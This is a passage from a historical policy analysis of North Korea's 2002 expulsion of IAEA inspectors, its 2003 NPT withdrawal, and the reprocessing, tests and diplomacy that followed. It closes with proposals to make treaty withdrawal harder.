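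Ri refused on 14 December. He argued that the freeze rested only on the Agreed Framework, so ending it was no business of the IAEA. The legal basis for monitoring had long been disputed, and North Korea now used that dispute as the Framework's critics might have feared. Ri asked the inspectors at Yongbyon to be present to remove and collect the seals and cameras. ElBaradei answered the same day that the agency needed time to work out which devices could be removed.

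A week later North Korea began without him. It went through the site in four days:

- **21 December, the reactor.** North Korean staff cut most of the seals and disabled surveillance equipment. They also removed the equipment protecting 20 damaged fuel rods in dry storage. The IAEA sent North Korea a list of the devices that safeguards still required, which it ignored.
- **22 December, the spent fuel pond.** Staff cut all the seals and disabled all the cameras around the 8,000 or so rods.
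- **23 December, the fuel factory.** Staff cut seals on production equipment and on large quantities of nuclear scrap.
- **23 and 24 December, the reprocessing plant.** Staff removed seals and disabled cameras. The seals there had covered a small amount of plutonium powder as well as plutonium in the waste tanks.

By 25 December operators were moving fresh fuel to the reactor, according to a statement from the IAEA that Sigal cites.

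North Korea said it needed the plants for electricity. ElBaradei replied in an IAEA press release that the reprocessing plant was "irrelevant" to producing electricity and that North Korea had no legitimate peaceful use for plutonium at the time. Ri wrote on 27 December that the plant was needed to prepare for the safe storage of spent fuel from the country's future power reactors, but those reactors were unfinished and had produced no spent fuel. ElBaradei's offer is stronger evidence against the electricity argument, because safeguards would have made it hard to divert plutonium unnoticed without stopping the small reactor from generating power.

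### The inspectors' last days

The inspectors at Yongbyon could not stop the work. In an account published by the IAEA, Yousry Abushady, the official responsible for safeguards in North Korea, says the inspectors saw North Korean staff turn off the surveillance equipment, remove the seals, cover the cameras and point them at the wall. Two historians of Korea whom Sigal cites found this curious, because it looked almost as if North Korea expected the agency to return.

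On 27 December Ri told ElBaradei that the inspectors' mission had "automatically come to its end" when the freeze ended, and asked him to withdraw them immediately. ElBaradei protested by letter that the agency needed them there while operators loaded the reactor and ran the reprocessing plant. The next day North Korean officials told the inspectors that the letter would get no reply and that they should leave. Only two inspectors remained by then, and they left on 31 December.

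The inspectors took home all the metal seals that North Korea had cut, along with the tapes and video cards from the 15 cameras that had monitored the site around the clock. About a hundred North Korean officials and staff watched the equipment come down. According to Abushady, the inspectors were treated with respect throughout and never feared for their safety.

The seals and recordings were evidence of where the fuel had been until the breach, but they could not help the IAEA account for it afterwards. The agency said it would have to reinstall its equipment and measure the nuclear material again to restore continuity of knowledge. This would have been difficult for the spent fuel, because inspectors had only an estimate of the plutonium in the rods to compare the new measurements with.

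### How quickly other states knew

The detection delay, *D*, was close to zero at every step. The IAEA (2002) announced the removal of the pond seals on the day it happened, and KCNA announced the same day that North Korea was starting to remove seals and cameras. On 23 December a source close to the agency told reporters that North Korea was cutting the seals at the reprocessing plant (Dawn, *N. Korea takes over IAEA-monitored lab*, 2002). The agency made its own announcement about that plant and the fuel factory on 24 December (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Re-Opens Nuclear Facilities, Agency Says*, 2002).

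| Step | Date | How others learned of it | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the freeze | 13 December | Ri's letter of 12 December | None; one day's advance notice |
| Seals at the reactor | 21 December | Inspectors told ElBaradei the same day, and the IAEA then issued a press release | About one day at most |
| Seals at the spent fuel pond | 22 December | IAEA press release | None |
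| Seals at the fuel factory | 23 December | IAEA press release of 24 December | One day |
| Seals at the reprocessing plant | 23–24 December | Press report of 23 December, IAEA press release of 24 December | Less than one day |
| Order to expel the inspectors | 27 December | IAEA press release | None |

Other states had some warning before North Korea cut the seals on the spent fuel pond, because Ri had threatened unilateral action ten days earlier. The monitoring system therefore did little to speed up detection of the seizure itself. Without IAEA cameras at Yongbyon, other governments would still have learned of it from North Korea's own statements.

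Monitoring did help in two other ways. Inspectors could confirm what North Korea was doing, so nobody had to decide whether its announcements were a bluff. Eight years of seals and recordings established that all the known rods were still in the pond when the breach began. Other governments therefore knew roughly how much plutonium North Korea could extract from these rods and that it had not started early on them, the two facts they most needed to estimate its breakout time.

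The expulsion of the inspectors made North Korea's next steps harder to detect. ElBaradei said on 27 December that losing the inspectors as well as the seals and cameras would practically end the agency's ability to monitor the programme, according to the IAEA's *Atomic Energy Agency Responds to Request to Remove Inspectors*. The next day he told CNN "we are completely out", according to the IAEA's *News Update on North Korea, 30 December 2002* (2002). North Korea had told him that it would restart the reprocessing plant within a month or two. Without inspectors, the agency could not observe whether the plant restarted or how much plutonium North Korea extracted.

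### From the Board to the Security Council

The Board of Governors met on 6 January 2003, 15 days after North Korea cut the seals on the pond. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, January 6* (2003) reproduces the resolution and the main speeches. The Board deplored North Korea's actions "in the strongest terms" and asked it to readmit the inspectors, restore the monitoring equipment and meet IAEA officials immediately. The Board warned that North Korea would be in further non-compliance with its safeguards agreement if it did not cooperate.

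The Board did not yet refer the case to the Security Council. ElBaradei welcomed its decision to give North Korea another opportunity to comply, but warned that the situation set a dangerous precedent for states to tolerate non-compliance. The American representative, Kenneth Brill, said North Korea was the first country to disable the IAEA's containment and surveillance systems unilaterally.

North Korea responded four days later by announcing that it was leaving the NPT. KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003) states that the withdrawal would take effect automatically and immediately, and that North Korea would be "totally free" of its safeguards agreement. The government blamed American hostility and the Board's resolution. It said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons and that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would be peaceful. North Korea's ambassador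 to the United Nations, Pak Gil Yon, said the withdrawal would take effect the next day, according to UN News (2003).

ElBaradei still wanted to give diplomacy a few weeks. On 12 February the Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance and voted to report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The vote was 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. Russia called the referral "premature and counterproductive", according to a statement in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). Russia said it would have supported the resolution if the United States and North Korea had first opened direct talks.

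News of the broken pond seals reached the public within hours. The IAEA knew all the important facts from the start, but its Board took 52 days to refer the case to the Security Council. The Board spent that time offering North Korea a chance to return to compliance and seeking agreement among its members. By then, more than half the time in the IAEA's longest planning estimate for turning spent fuel into weapon components had passed, although North Korea still had to restart its reprocessing plant. The Security Council had yet to decide on any response.

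### The argument over one day's notice

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal (some recent papers mistakenly give six). A notice served on 10 January 2003 would therefore have expired on 10 April, but North Korea claimed to be out of the treaty from 11 January.

North Korea based this claim on its 1993 notice of withdrawal, which it had suspended one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In its view, the suspension had only paused the notice period, which it could resume whenever it liked. It cited its June 1993 joint statement with the United States, which described the suspension as lasting as long as North Korea thought necessary. In the account of 21 January, it also quoted an American official who had said in December 1993 that his government understood North Korea's "unique status".

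The United States had been willing to leave the point vague in 1993 because the suspension kept North Korea in the treaty. This gives North Korea's argument some basis, but the argument is weak. The notice period exists to give other states time to respond, and a notice from 1993 gave no useful warning of a withdrawal in 2003. If suspended notices kept their force indefinitely, any party could suspend its notice a day before it took effect and keep the right to leave at one day's notice. ElBaradei called the claim to a unique status "legally untenable" and said that both the Board and the IAEA's General Conference had rejected it. On the day of the announcement, he said a withdrawal could take effect only after three months.

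The old notice also had to state North Korea's reasons for withdrawing, and Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) identify two: an American and South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of IAEA inspectors. In 2003 North Korea also relied on newer events, such as Bush's "axis of evil" speech, the end of the oil deliveries and the latest Board resolution. If it needed those events to justify leaving, it arguably had to give a new notice and wait another three months.

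Even so, an inadequate notice may not make a withdrawal void. Kirgis (2003), an American professor of international law, observes in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that Article X makes the notice period a promise, not a condition for a valid withdrawal. One could argue that the withdrawal took effect after three months whatever North Korea intended, but Kirgis did not think even this was certain. If it took effect at once, any state that could show harm from the missing notice would in theory be entitled to reparation.

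### The reasons for leaving and the breach of safeguards

North Korea's reasons are harder to challenge than its notice. Article X lets each party judge its own reasons, so according to Kirgis, the legal question does not depend on whether the United States really threatened North Korea. The events that a state cites must relate to the subject matter of the treaty, and an alleged threat of nuclear attack plausibly does. Customary international law may also require a state to decide in good faith, but the NPT gives no court or committee the power to judge whether it has.

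The IAEA had considered North Korea non-compliant since 1993, but North Korea could probably still withdraw from the treaty lawfully. Article X does not limit the right to withdraw to states in good standing, and reading such a limit into it would mean that the states most determined to leave could never do so lawfully. The argument against allowing a state to withdraw while in breach is that it could enjoy the benefits of membership, break the rules and leave when inspectors caught it.

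Under the general law of treaties, a state that withdraws remains responsible for breaches it committed while a party. North Korea cut the seals and ordered the inspectors out before it announced its withdrawal, so it was still a party when it seized the material, however the notice period is interpreted.

North Korea argued in its defence that its safeguards agreement had been in "virtual suspension" since June 1993. But by its own account, it still had to accept inspections that preserved the continuity of safeguards. Cutting the seals destroyed that continuity, so the seizure is difficult to justify even on its own narrower view of its duties.

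North Korea had signed the safeguards agreement to meet its obligation under Article III of the NPT, so Article 26 of the agreement keeps it in force only "as long as" North Korea is party to the treaty. When the Board declared on 12 February that the agreement remained binding, the three months' notice required for withdrawal had not yet run out. Kirgis notes that the Security Council could still treat the withdrawal, together with the expulsion of inspectors and the restarted plants, as a threat to peace and impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoed them.

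### How the treaty's members have treated North Korea since

Du Preez and Potter wrote that most observers expected North Korea's membership to end on 10 April 2003. But neither the treaty's depositaries (the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, which formally receive its documents) nor the other members had issued a statement saying so. VOA's *Waiting Period Ends on North Korean Nuclear Treaty Withdraw* (2003) reported that when the waiting period expired, Japan said it still considered North Korea bound by the treaty because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure.

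The treaty's members have since avoided settling whether North Korea is still a party. They hold a conference every five years to review the treaty, and North Korea did not attend the 2005 conference, the first after it announced its withdrawal. The chair dealt with its status by holding its nameplate aside. According to the International Peace Institute, United Nations documents in 2010 still listed North Korea among the parties, with a note that its status was uncertain.

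The institute gives several reasons for this reluctance. If the members do not acknowledge the withdrawal and North Korea later returns, other states will have no official withdrawal to cite as a precedent. If the members did acknowledge it, they would have to either punish a state for using a right that Article X grants or do nothing, which might suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. They would also have to recognise a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had promised under the NPT not to acquire such weapons.

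The treaty members' silence on whether North Korea is still a member has kept open a diplomatic route back, but it has also let North Korea use its return in bargaining. The silence also leaves unclear whether the IAEA still has a legal right to inspect the country's nuclear material, because the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as North Korea's membership.

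## From spent fuel to nuclear tests, and the response of other states, 2003 to 2009

After the last IAEA inspectors left on 31 December 2002, nobody outside North Korea could check what was happening to the 8,000 fuel rods. Other governments had to rely on satellite pictures, air samples and North Korea's own statements, which often conflicted.

### The rods leave the pond

The rods were in 400 steel canisters in a storage pond about a quarter of a mile from the reprocessing plant. Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, estimated that North Korea's technicians could safely empty eight to ten canisters a day at best, and so unpack the whole stock in 40 to 50 days. Because some of the equipment was in poor condition, his full range was one to six months. North Korea could start reprocessing the first rods while it was still unpacking the rest.

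Wolfsthal also reported that American officials were confident they could tell from a distance when reprocessing began. By the end of January 2003, US satellites had detected trucks that might have been carrying rods from the pond to the plant, or fresh fuel to the reactor, which North Korea restarted in late February.

### Three claims of finished reprocessing

North Korea first said at talks in Beijing on 23–25 April 2003 that it had finished reprocessing the rods, according to testimony by the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, in Arms Control Today's *Chronology*. The Congressional Research Service (2003) wrote that few people believed the claim. The Washington Times (2003) reported that South Korean media had quoted officials as saying that North Korea repeated it to American diplomats in New York on 8 July. North Korea made the claim publicly on 2 October.

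The April claim was false by North Korea's own later account. In January 2004 it told American visitors that reprocessing had run from mid-January to the end of June 2003. At the daily capacity the plant's staff gave the visitors, 50 tonnes of fuel would have taken about 133 days of uninterrupted work, but only about 100 days had passed between mid-January and the Beijing talks. North Korea had a reason to exaggerate, because governments that thought they were too late to prevent reprocessing would see less point in an attack.

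The July claim was harder to dismiss. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is difficult to contain, and several news organisations reported that month that American sensors had picked it up. But the BBC's *North Korea's Intelligence* (2003), a commentary that the Carnegie Endowment republished, points out that the gas could not show how many rods North Korea had processed. North Korea might even have released some of the gas deliberately to exaggerate how much plutonium it had.

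Reports that month disagreed about almost everything else:

- The head of South Korea's intelligence agency said that North Korea had reprocessed only "a small number" of rods, according to PBS NewsHour's *South Korea Accuses North of Working to Produce Nuclear Weapons* (2003).
- Fox News reported that the United States had several intelligence sources confirming active reprocessing at Yongbyon.
- American officials suspected a bluff because satellites had seen no activity at Yongbyon, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Secret nuclear plant detected in North Korea* (2003).
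- The New York Times reported that the krypton seemed to come from somewhere other than Yongbyon, perhaps a second plant hidden in the mountains, according to VOA.

The claim that North Korea had a secret plant has gained little support since. Later estimates of its plutonium assume that it used the known plant at Yongbyon. As late as October 2003, Powell said that the United States had no evidence that North Korea had reprocessed the rods, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003). Other states had learned of the broken seals within a day, but more than eight months after reprocessing reportedly began, they still could not agree on whether it had taken place.

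### Hecker's visit to Yongbyon

On 8 January 2004, North Korea showed Yongbyon to an unofficial American delegation that included Siegfried Hecker, a senior scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. His testimony to a Senate committee, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004), describes what he saw and what he could not confirm.

Many canisters were missing from the storage pond and others stood open. Hecker chose one of the closed canisters at random, and when his hosts opened it under water, it was empty. He concluded that the rods were no longer in the pond. North Korea could have moved them to another store, but he thought this would have created a serious health and safety hazard.

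The reprocessing plant was in good repair, and its staff answered his technical questions competently. He judged that they could have processed the whole stock. But the plant was idle when he saw it, and he could not tell whether it had operated in the first half of 2003. His hosts also showed him a glass jar that they said held 200 grams of plutonium metal from the recent work. The contents were slightly warm and the jar's box was radioactive, which is consistent with plutonium. He had no instruments to identify the metal, and finding its age would have required laboratory measurements.

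Hecker believed North Korea invited the delegation because it feared the United States did not believe its claims. The deputy foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, said that North Korea had first meant to store the plutonium for peaceful use, then decided to use it for weapons because of American hostility. He also worried that Washington might treat the delegation's findings as a pretext for an attack. North Korea wanted others to believe that it had a deterrent, so it had a motive to reveal the breakout once the vulnerable stage was over. A state that wanted only the material would have no such motive.

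The empty pond and the working plant make reprocessing by far the most likely explanation. The reported duration is also plausible. In a 2021 report quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA said that about five months was consistent with the time needed to reprocess a full reactor load, based on plant design information North Korea had supplied in 1992.

### How much plutonium North Korea separated

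Albright and Brannan (2006), in *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006*, estimated that North Korea had extracted 20 to 28 kg of plutonium from the rods. They based the upper figure on the assumption that it processed all of the rods with small losses, and the lower one on their confidence that it had processed at least most of them. At an assumed 4 to 5 kg per weapon, the plutonium would be enough for four to seven weapons.

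North Korea shut down the restarted reactor in April 2005 and announced in May that it had removed another 8,000 rods for reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea* (2006). Albright and Brannan thought that this second load contained 10 to 15 kg of plutonium, but they could not tell whether North Korea had separated any of it by mid-2006. They estimated that the country had separated 20 to 53 kg of plutonium in total, including any from before 1992.

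*North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008) discusses press reports that North Korea later declared about 30 kg of plutonium. The estimates imply that fully reprocessing both loads would have yielded 30 to 43 kg, even without the disputed earlier plutonium, so the declared amount was possible but at the low end. Inspectors could have reduced this uncertainty by measuring the material during reprocessing.

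### The Security Council in 2003

The Security Council received the IAEA's report on 19 February 2003 and referred it to experts from its member states. A diplomat privately joked to Reuters that the Council would "continue to study the ball" and pass it on, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). The Council did not discuss the case again until 9 April, the day before a full notice period would have expired.

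The United States wanted a public statement criticising North Korea. China blocked it on 8 April at a meeting of the Security Council's five permanent members, with strong support from Russia. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the Council could not help by intervening at that point, and Russia's ambassador called condemnation "a bad idea". After the full meeting, the Council's president told reporters only that the members were concerned.

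Both governments wanted the United States to negotiate directly with North Korea. Washington refused, because it blamed direct talks for the failed Agreed Framework and wanted North Korea's neighbours to share responsibility for a new deal. North Korea rejected any wider forum. The dispute over who should attend the talks lasted through most of the time North Korea says it was reprocessing the fuel.

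Sanctions faced obstacles besides a Chinese veto. The American deputy ambassador had said in February that sanctions were "not an issue right now", partly to reassure states that feared escalation. On 6 April North Korea called the Council's involvement "a prelude to war". It also reportedly persuaded a summit of 116 non-aligned states to drop a call for the country to reverse its withdrawal.

According to a diplomat quoted by Reuters, China cut off oil to North Korea for three days after a missile test on 10 March. China officially called the interruption unintentional. If the diplomat was right, China could put pressure on North Korea within days and without a vote, but it did so only briefly, to protest against a missile test. Nobody knows whether a longer cut would have stopped the reprocessing.

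The United States may also have missed an opportunity in January. Alexander Losyukov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that when he visited Pyongyang that month, North Korea offered to readmit inspectors under certain conditions in return for American security guarantees. Losyukov may have been too ready to trust the offer, since he was also convinced that North Korea had no nuclear weapons programme. But the United States rejected this approach without finding out whether the offer was genuine, at a time when most of the plutonium was probably still in the rods.

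### Why no government used force

President Bush never ruled out force. In March 2003 he called it "our last choice", and the United States sent long-range bombers to Guam to deter North Korea during the Iraq crisis. There were several reasons not to strike.

Seoul was still within range of North Korean artillery, as it had been when the Pentagon planned a strike in 1994. Ashton Carter, who had worked on that plan, told a Harvard audience in September 2003 that the planners had been sure they could destroy the North Korean regime in three to four weeks. But the war would have taken place "in the suburbs of Seoul", he said, according to The Harvard Crimson.

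South Korea again opposed taking that risk. Its president-elect, Roh Moo-hyun, said on 19 February that he opposed "even considering" an attack at that stage because it could provoke war. Russia also rejected preventive strikes. China insisted on a peaceful solution, and American officials needed its help to pressure North Korea.

The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq, which it did in March, about two months after North Korea says it started reprocessing. In a February speech in the Congressional Record, one senator feared that Iraq was drawing attention away from a threat in Korea that was at least as urgent. The speech is evidence of distraction, but not that the United States would otherwise have attacked North Korea. The invasion probably also made North Korea less willing to compromise. Its government said the lesson was that disarming through inspections leads to war and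 that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could prevent one.

Finally, a strike became less useful as North Korea moved the fuel. On 5 March a group of former officials, including William Perry, who had prepared the 1994 plan as defense secretary, warned that North Korea was putting the rods beyond the reach of air strikes. Moving tonnes of radioactive fuel was slow and conspicuous, but its plutonium would be far easier to hide once separated. Carter told the Harvard audience that in 1994 "we knew where the plutonium was", but that this was no longer true.

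When the inspectors left, the rods were almost certainly still in the pond, so doubt about their location cannot explain why nobody attacked in the first weeks. The risk to Seoul and South Korea's opposition to a strike are better explanations. By the summer, not knowing where the plutonium was would probably have been enough by itself to rule out a strike that could eliminate it.

### The Six-Party Talks

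North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States first met for talks in Beijing on 27–29 August 2003. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing about eight weeks earlier. It was therefore too late to negotiate keeping the plutonium in the rods. North Korea would have to agree to give up separated plutonium and possibly weapons, which would be harder to verify.

North Korea proposed a staged exchange in which it would dismantle its nuclear facility and stop testing and exporting missiles in return for a non-aggression treaty, diplomatic relations, more food aid, renewed oil deliveries and the promised reactors. At the same meeting it threatened to test a nuclear weapon. In October, Bush offered a written guarantee that the United States would not attack, but he refused a formal treaty.

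A second round of talks in February 2004 brought little progress. North Korea wanted to keep a peaceful nuclear programme, while the United States, Japan and South Korea wanted it to dismantle everything and admit to enriching uranium, which it denied doing. On 10 February 2005 North Korea announced that it had nuclear weapons and suspended its participation in the talks. It unloaded the second batch of fuel during this break, again with no inspectors present.

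The talks resumed in July 2005, and on 19 September the six governments agreed on a joint statement. North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes and to return to the NPT and safeguards. The United States said it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea. The other five governments agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time", but the parties almost immediately disagreed about what this meant.

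That month the United States also moved to impose sanctions on Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macao that it accused of laundering money and dealing with North Korea. North Korea said it would keep its weapons as long as its funds there remained frozen. The six parties met once more in November, then not again until December 2006. The measure may have been justified as financial enforcement, but it gave North Korea a new reason to delay the agreement. North Korea might have delayed anyway, since the parties had not settled the dispute over the reactor.

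### The missile and nuclear tests of 2006

On 5 July 2006 North Korea launched seven missiles, including a long-range Taepodong-2, according to China Daily (2006). Ten days later the Security Council unanimously urged the North to return to the talks, abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT soon.

On 3 October 2006, North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council issued a statement in response on 6 October, and North Korea carried out the test on 9 October. The yield was under 1 kiloton, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. Even so, the test removed any doubt that North Korea had a weapons programme. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (2006) described the year's nuclear and missile tests as showing an intent to stage a "nuclear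 breakout", although North Korea had seized the material almost four years earlier.

On 14 October the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures. The resolution imposed sanctions and embargoes on some goods and equipment, and demanded that North Korea conduct no more nuclear or missile tests and retract its withdrawal from the NPT. The Council made this binding demand for retraction 45 months after North Korea announced its withdrawal.

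The negotiations over the text show the limits of the new consensus. Arms Control Today's *North Korean Test Provokes Widespread Condemnation* describes Chinese reservations about proposed inspections. In debates over Iran, China and Russia had also argued that a resolution citing Chapter VII should name Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force. They feared that a broader reference could later be used as a legal justification for military action.

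The Council imposed sanctions just five days after the test, whereas in 2003 it had failed to agree even on a critical statement. The procedure was the same in both years, but China and Russia had changed their position by the time of the test, when North Korea already had the plutonium.

### From the first letter to the first test

The table counts days from North Korea's letter to the IAEA of 12 December 2002. The dates for reprocessing are North Korea's own.

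| Date | North Korea | Other states and the IAEA | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | Announces the end of the freeze | IAEA proposes technical talks | 0 |
| 22 December 2002 | Cuts the seals on the spent fuel pond | IAEA announces the breach the same day | 10 |
| 31 December 2002 | Last inspectors leave | IAEA Board meets six days later | 19 |
| 10 January 2003 | Announces withdrawal from the NPT | IAEA disputes the one-day notice | 29 |
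| Mid-January 2003 | Starts reprocessing | US satellites see trucks by the end of the month | About 34 |
| 19 February 2003 | Reprocessing continues | Security Council refers the case to experts | 69 |
| 9 April 2003 | Reprocessing continues | Security Council meets but issues no statement | 118 |
| End of June 2003 | Finishes reprocessing | Governments disagree about whether it has | About 200 |
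| 27 August 2003 | Joins the Six-Party Talks | First round opens | 258 |
| 8 January 2004 | Shows the empty pond to Hecker | Hecker reports to the US Senate on 21 January | 392 |
| 10 February 2005 | Says it has nuclear weapons and suspends talks | Talks resume in July | 791 |
| 19 September 2005 | Promises to abandon its weapons | Six governments issue the joint statement | 1,012 |
| 5 July 2006 | Launches seven missiles | Security Council adopts a resolution on 15 July | 1,301 |
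| 3 October 2006 | Announces a nuclear test | Security Council issues a statement on 6 October | 1,391 |
| 9 October 2006 | Tests a nuclear device | Security Council imposes sanctions on 14 October | 1,397 |

Measured from the cutting of the pond seals, the breakout time was about 190 days if the prohibited result was separated plutonium from all the rods, and 1,387 days, or almost four years, if it was a nuclear test. Other states could use those 190 days to keep the plutonium in large, traceable fuel rods. Afterwards they could still offer incentives or impose sanctions, but they could no longer rely on a strike on Yongbyon to eliminate the plutonium.

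The time available to stop North Korea from separating enough plutonium for a first weapon was even shorter than 190 days. If it worked at a steady rate from mid-January, it would have separated 8 kg, one significant quantity, by early March. This was ten or eleven weeks after it cut the seals and just after the Security Council sent the case to its experts.

The test date is also weak evidence of when North Korea had its first usable weapon. It had threatened to test as early as August 2003, and it could choose the date for political reasons. It may have needed much of the time before the test to develop a device, or it may have had one years earlier. Other states had proof only after four years, but they probably had less time than that to prevent a weapon.

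### The inspectors' return and second expulsion

The Six-Party Talks produced a further agreement on 13 February 2007. IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon on 14 July, four and a half years after leaving, and confirmed that the reactor and the reprocessing plant were shut down. The agency had verified nothing in the meantime and could draw no conclusions about North Korea's nuclear activities, according to its 2007 report, reproduced by the Acronym Institute. In exchange for the shutdown, North Korea received oil and recovered its money from Banco Delta Asia. It began dismantling its plants and destroyed the reactor's cooling tower in June 2008.

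The agreement ran into trouble over whether North Korea had declared all its nuclear material. On 24 September 2008 the IAEA removed its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request. On 9 October North Korea barred inspectors from all of Yongbyon. Two days later the United States took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and on 13 October North Korea let the inspectors back in, having learned that it could bargain with their access as well as with the material.

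On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, which it described as a satellite launch, and the Security Council condemned the launch on 13 April. The next day North Korea told inspectors that it was ending all cooperation and that they should leave as soon as possible. The IAEA says its inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves on 15 April and left on 16 April.

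The second breakout was faster than the first. In 2002, about five weeks passed between North Korea's first letter and the reported start of reprocessing. On 25 April 2009, 11 days after ordering the inspectors out, North Korea announced that it was reprocessing again, according to Fox News' *Timeline of North Korea's Nuclear, Missile Programs*. It conducted its second nuclear test in May. It did not have to wait for the new material because it already had a stock of separated plutonium. On 12 June the Security Council tightened the arms embargo and added financial restrictions.

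### Whether safeguards or governments failed

One reading of these events is that governments failed even though safeguards worked. The IAEA had confirmed for eight years that the rods were in place, and it reported the breach immediately. Carter told a Senate panel in February 2003 that events at Yongbyon were "a huge foreign-policy defeat" for the United States, according to RFE/RL. The freeze also had a lasting effect on the larger unfinished reactor at Yongbyon, which could have produced enough plutonium for about ten weapons a year. When Hecker drove past it in 2004, he saw cracked concrete and corroded steel, and concluded that North Korea would need a major construction project to finish it.

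Monitoring alerted other states to North Korea's first breach, but they knew much less about what it did after it expelled the inspectors. In the months when they could still have stopped the reprocessing, they did not know how much fuel North Korea had processed, and some officials doubted that it had processed any. A monitoring system that the host state can switch off gives reliable warning of the first step but much poorer warning of later ones.

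The record of 2003 largely supports a second reading, that warning has little value without an agreed response. Governments knew about the seizure at once, then spent months arguing over whether to involve the Security Council and who should negotiate with whom. In March, the former officials' group urged Washington to state clearly that it would not tolerate reprocessing and was prepared to use force to prevent it. North Korea says it had by then been reprocessing for about seven weeks.

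But an agreement would have helped only if governments were willing to carry it out. The likely harm to South Korea would have weighed against carrying out an agreed strike in 2003, just as it had weighed against a strike in 1994. A previously agreed cut in Chinese oil supplies might have been more credible, because China could have imposed it quickly without starting a war. But China's own interests make it doubtful that it would have agreed, and North Korea might have accepted the hardship.

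The warning also had some value without an agreed response. It gave governments several years for diplomacy before the first test, and that diplomacy later brought the inspectors back and stopped plutonium production for a time. The International Peace Institute judged in 2010 that the multilateral effort had failed so far, but recognised the Agreed Framework as a period of real success. The second reading therefore better explains why nobody stopped the reprocessing, though it goes too far if it implies that the warning was useless.

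### North Korea's arsenal today

North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests, the most recent in September 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the country had about 50 assembled warheads in January 2025. Outsiders cannot verify that number, and IAEA inspectors have not been in the country since April 2009.

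## Attempts to close the gap, and Iran's uninspected uranium, 2004 to 2026

North Korea is still the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* warns that others, such as Iran, could seriously weaken the treaty by withdrawing too. Amending Article X to prevent withdrawals is nearly impossible. An amendment needs approval from a majority of members, including every recognised nuclear-armed member and every member with a seat on the IAEA's Board. Even then it binds only states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep its right to withdraw could decline to ratify. Reformers have therefore concentrated on what should happen to a state and its nuclear material when it leaves.

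### A standing resolution of the Security Council

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the treaty, has campaigned for reform ever since. In January 2006, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Containing Crises in the Nuclear Non-Pro Regime* (2006), he called on the Security Council to adopt a general, binding resolution that would automatically authorise three steps against any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. In his fuller versions of the proposal, such a state would have to give inspectors wider rights than its safeguards agreement provides, suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and accept safeguards on its existing plants and material that would continue if it left the NPT.

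Ford, who worked on non-proliferation at the US State Department, describes a version from 2020 in which Goldschmidt accepted that nobody could deny a state its right to leave under Article X, but wanted to make leaving less attractive.

The proposal would mainly shorten the response time, *R*. Once a case arises, each permanent member of the Council knows which state it would be punishing and whether that state is a friend. Adopting a general rule when no case is pending postpones that problem. Baruch had the same aim in 1946 when he wanted penalties written into the treaty.

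The rule might still have come too late in 2003, because the Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance on 12 February, about four weeks after the date North Korea gave for the start of reprocessing. If the unresolved finding of April 1993 had been enough to trigger the rule, a binding ban on reprocessing would have applied before North Korea removed the seals. North Korea might have ignored the ban, but the Council could then have moved straight to penalties instead of spending months arguing over whether to get involved.

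The Council has never adopted the resolution. New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* calls Goldschmidt the idea's most diligent champion. In Ford's view, the failure to act has "certainly not been due to a lack of ideas". Permanent members have an obvious reason to hesitate, since each would give up the power to protect an ally or bargain with its vote in cases it cannot foresee. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, have objected at NPT meetings to any reinterpretation of Article X because they regard withdrawal as a sovereign right. Many also resent new duties for states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-armed members keep their weapons.

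### Safeguards that outlast membership, and the return of imports

NPT safeguards cover all of a member's nuclear material, but they lapse when its membership ends. An older type of agreement covers particular items, such as an imported reactor, and stays in force as long as the item and the material produced in it remain relevant. North Korea's 1977 agreement on its Soviet research reactor was of this type. Reformers proposed that exporters sell nuclear equipment only to buyers that accepted such an agreement as a fallback. A buyer that left the NPT would then still have to admit inspectors to the imported plant.

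Exporters could also reserve the right to take their goods back. American law already requires such a clause in the agreements under which the United States exports reactors and fuel. The right is hard to exercise because a reactor that has run for years is too radioactive to dismantle and ship quickly, and spent fuel can leave only if the host state admits the casks and crews. The clause is more useful as grounds for cutting off fresh fuel and spare parts.

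Importing countries have resisted such conditions because Article IV of the NPT recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and they suspect exporters of rationing it. Exporters also have a commercial reason for caution, since an exporter that insists on strict terms may lose the sale to a more lenient competitor.

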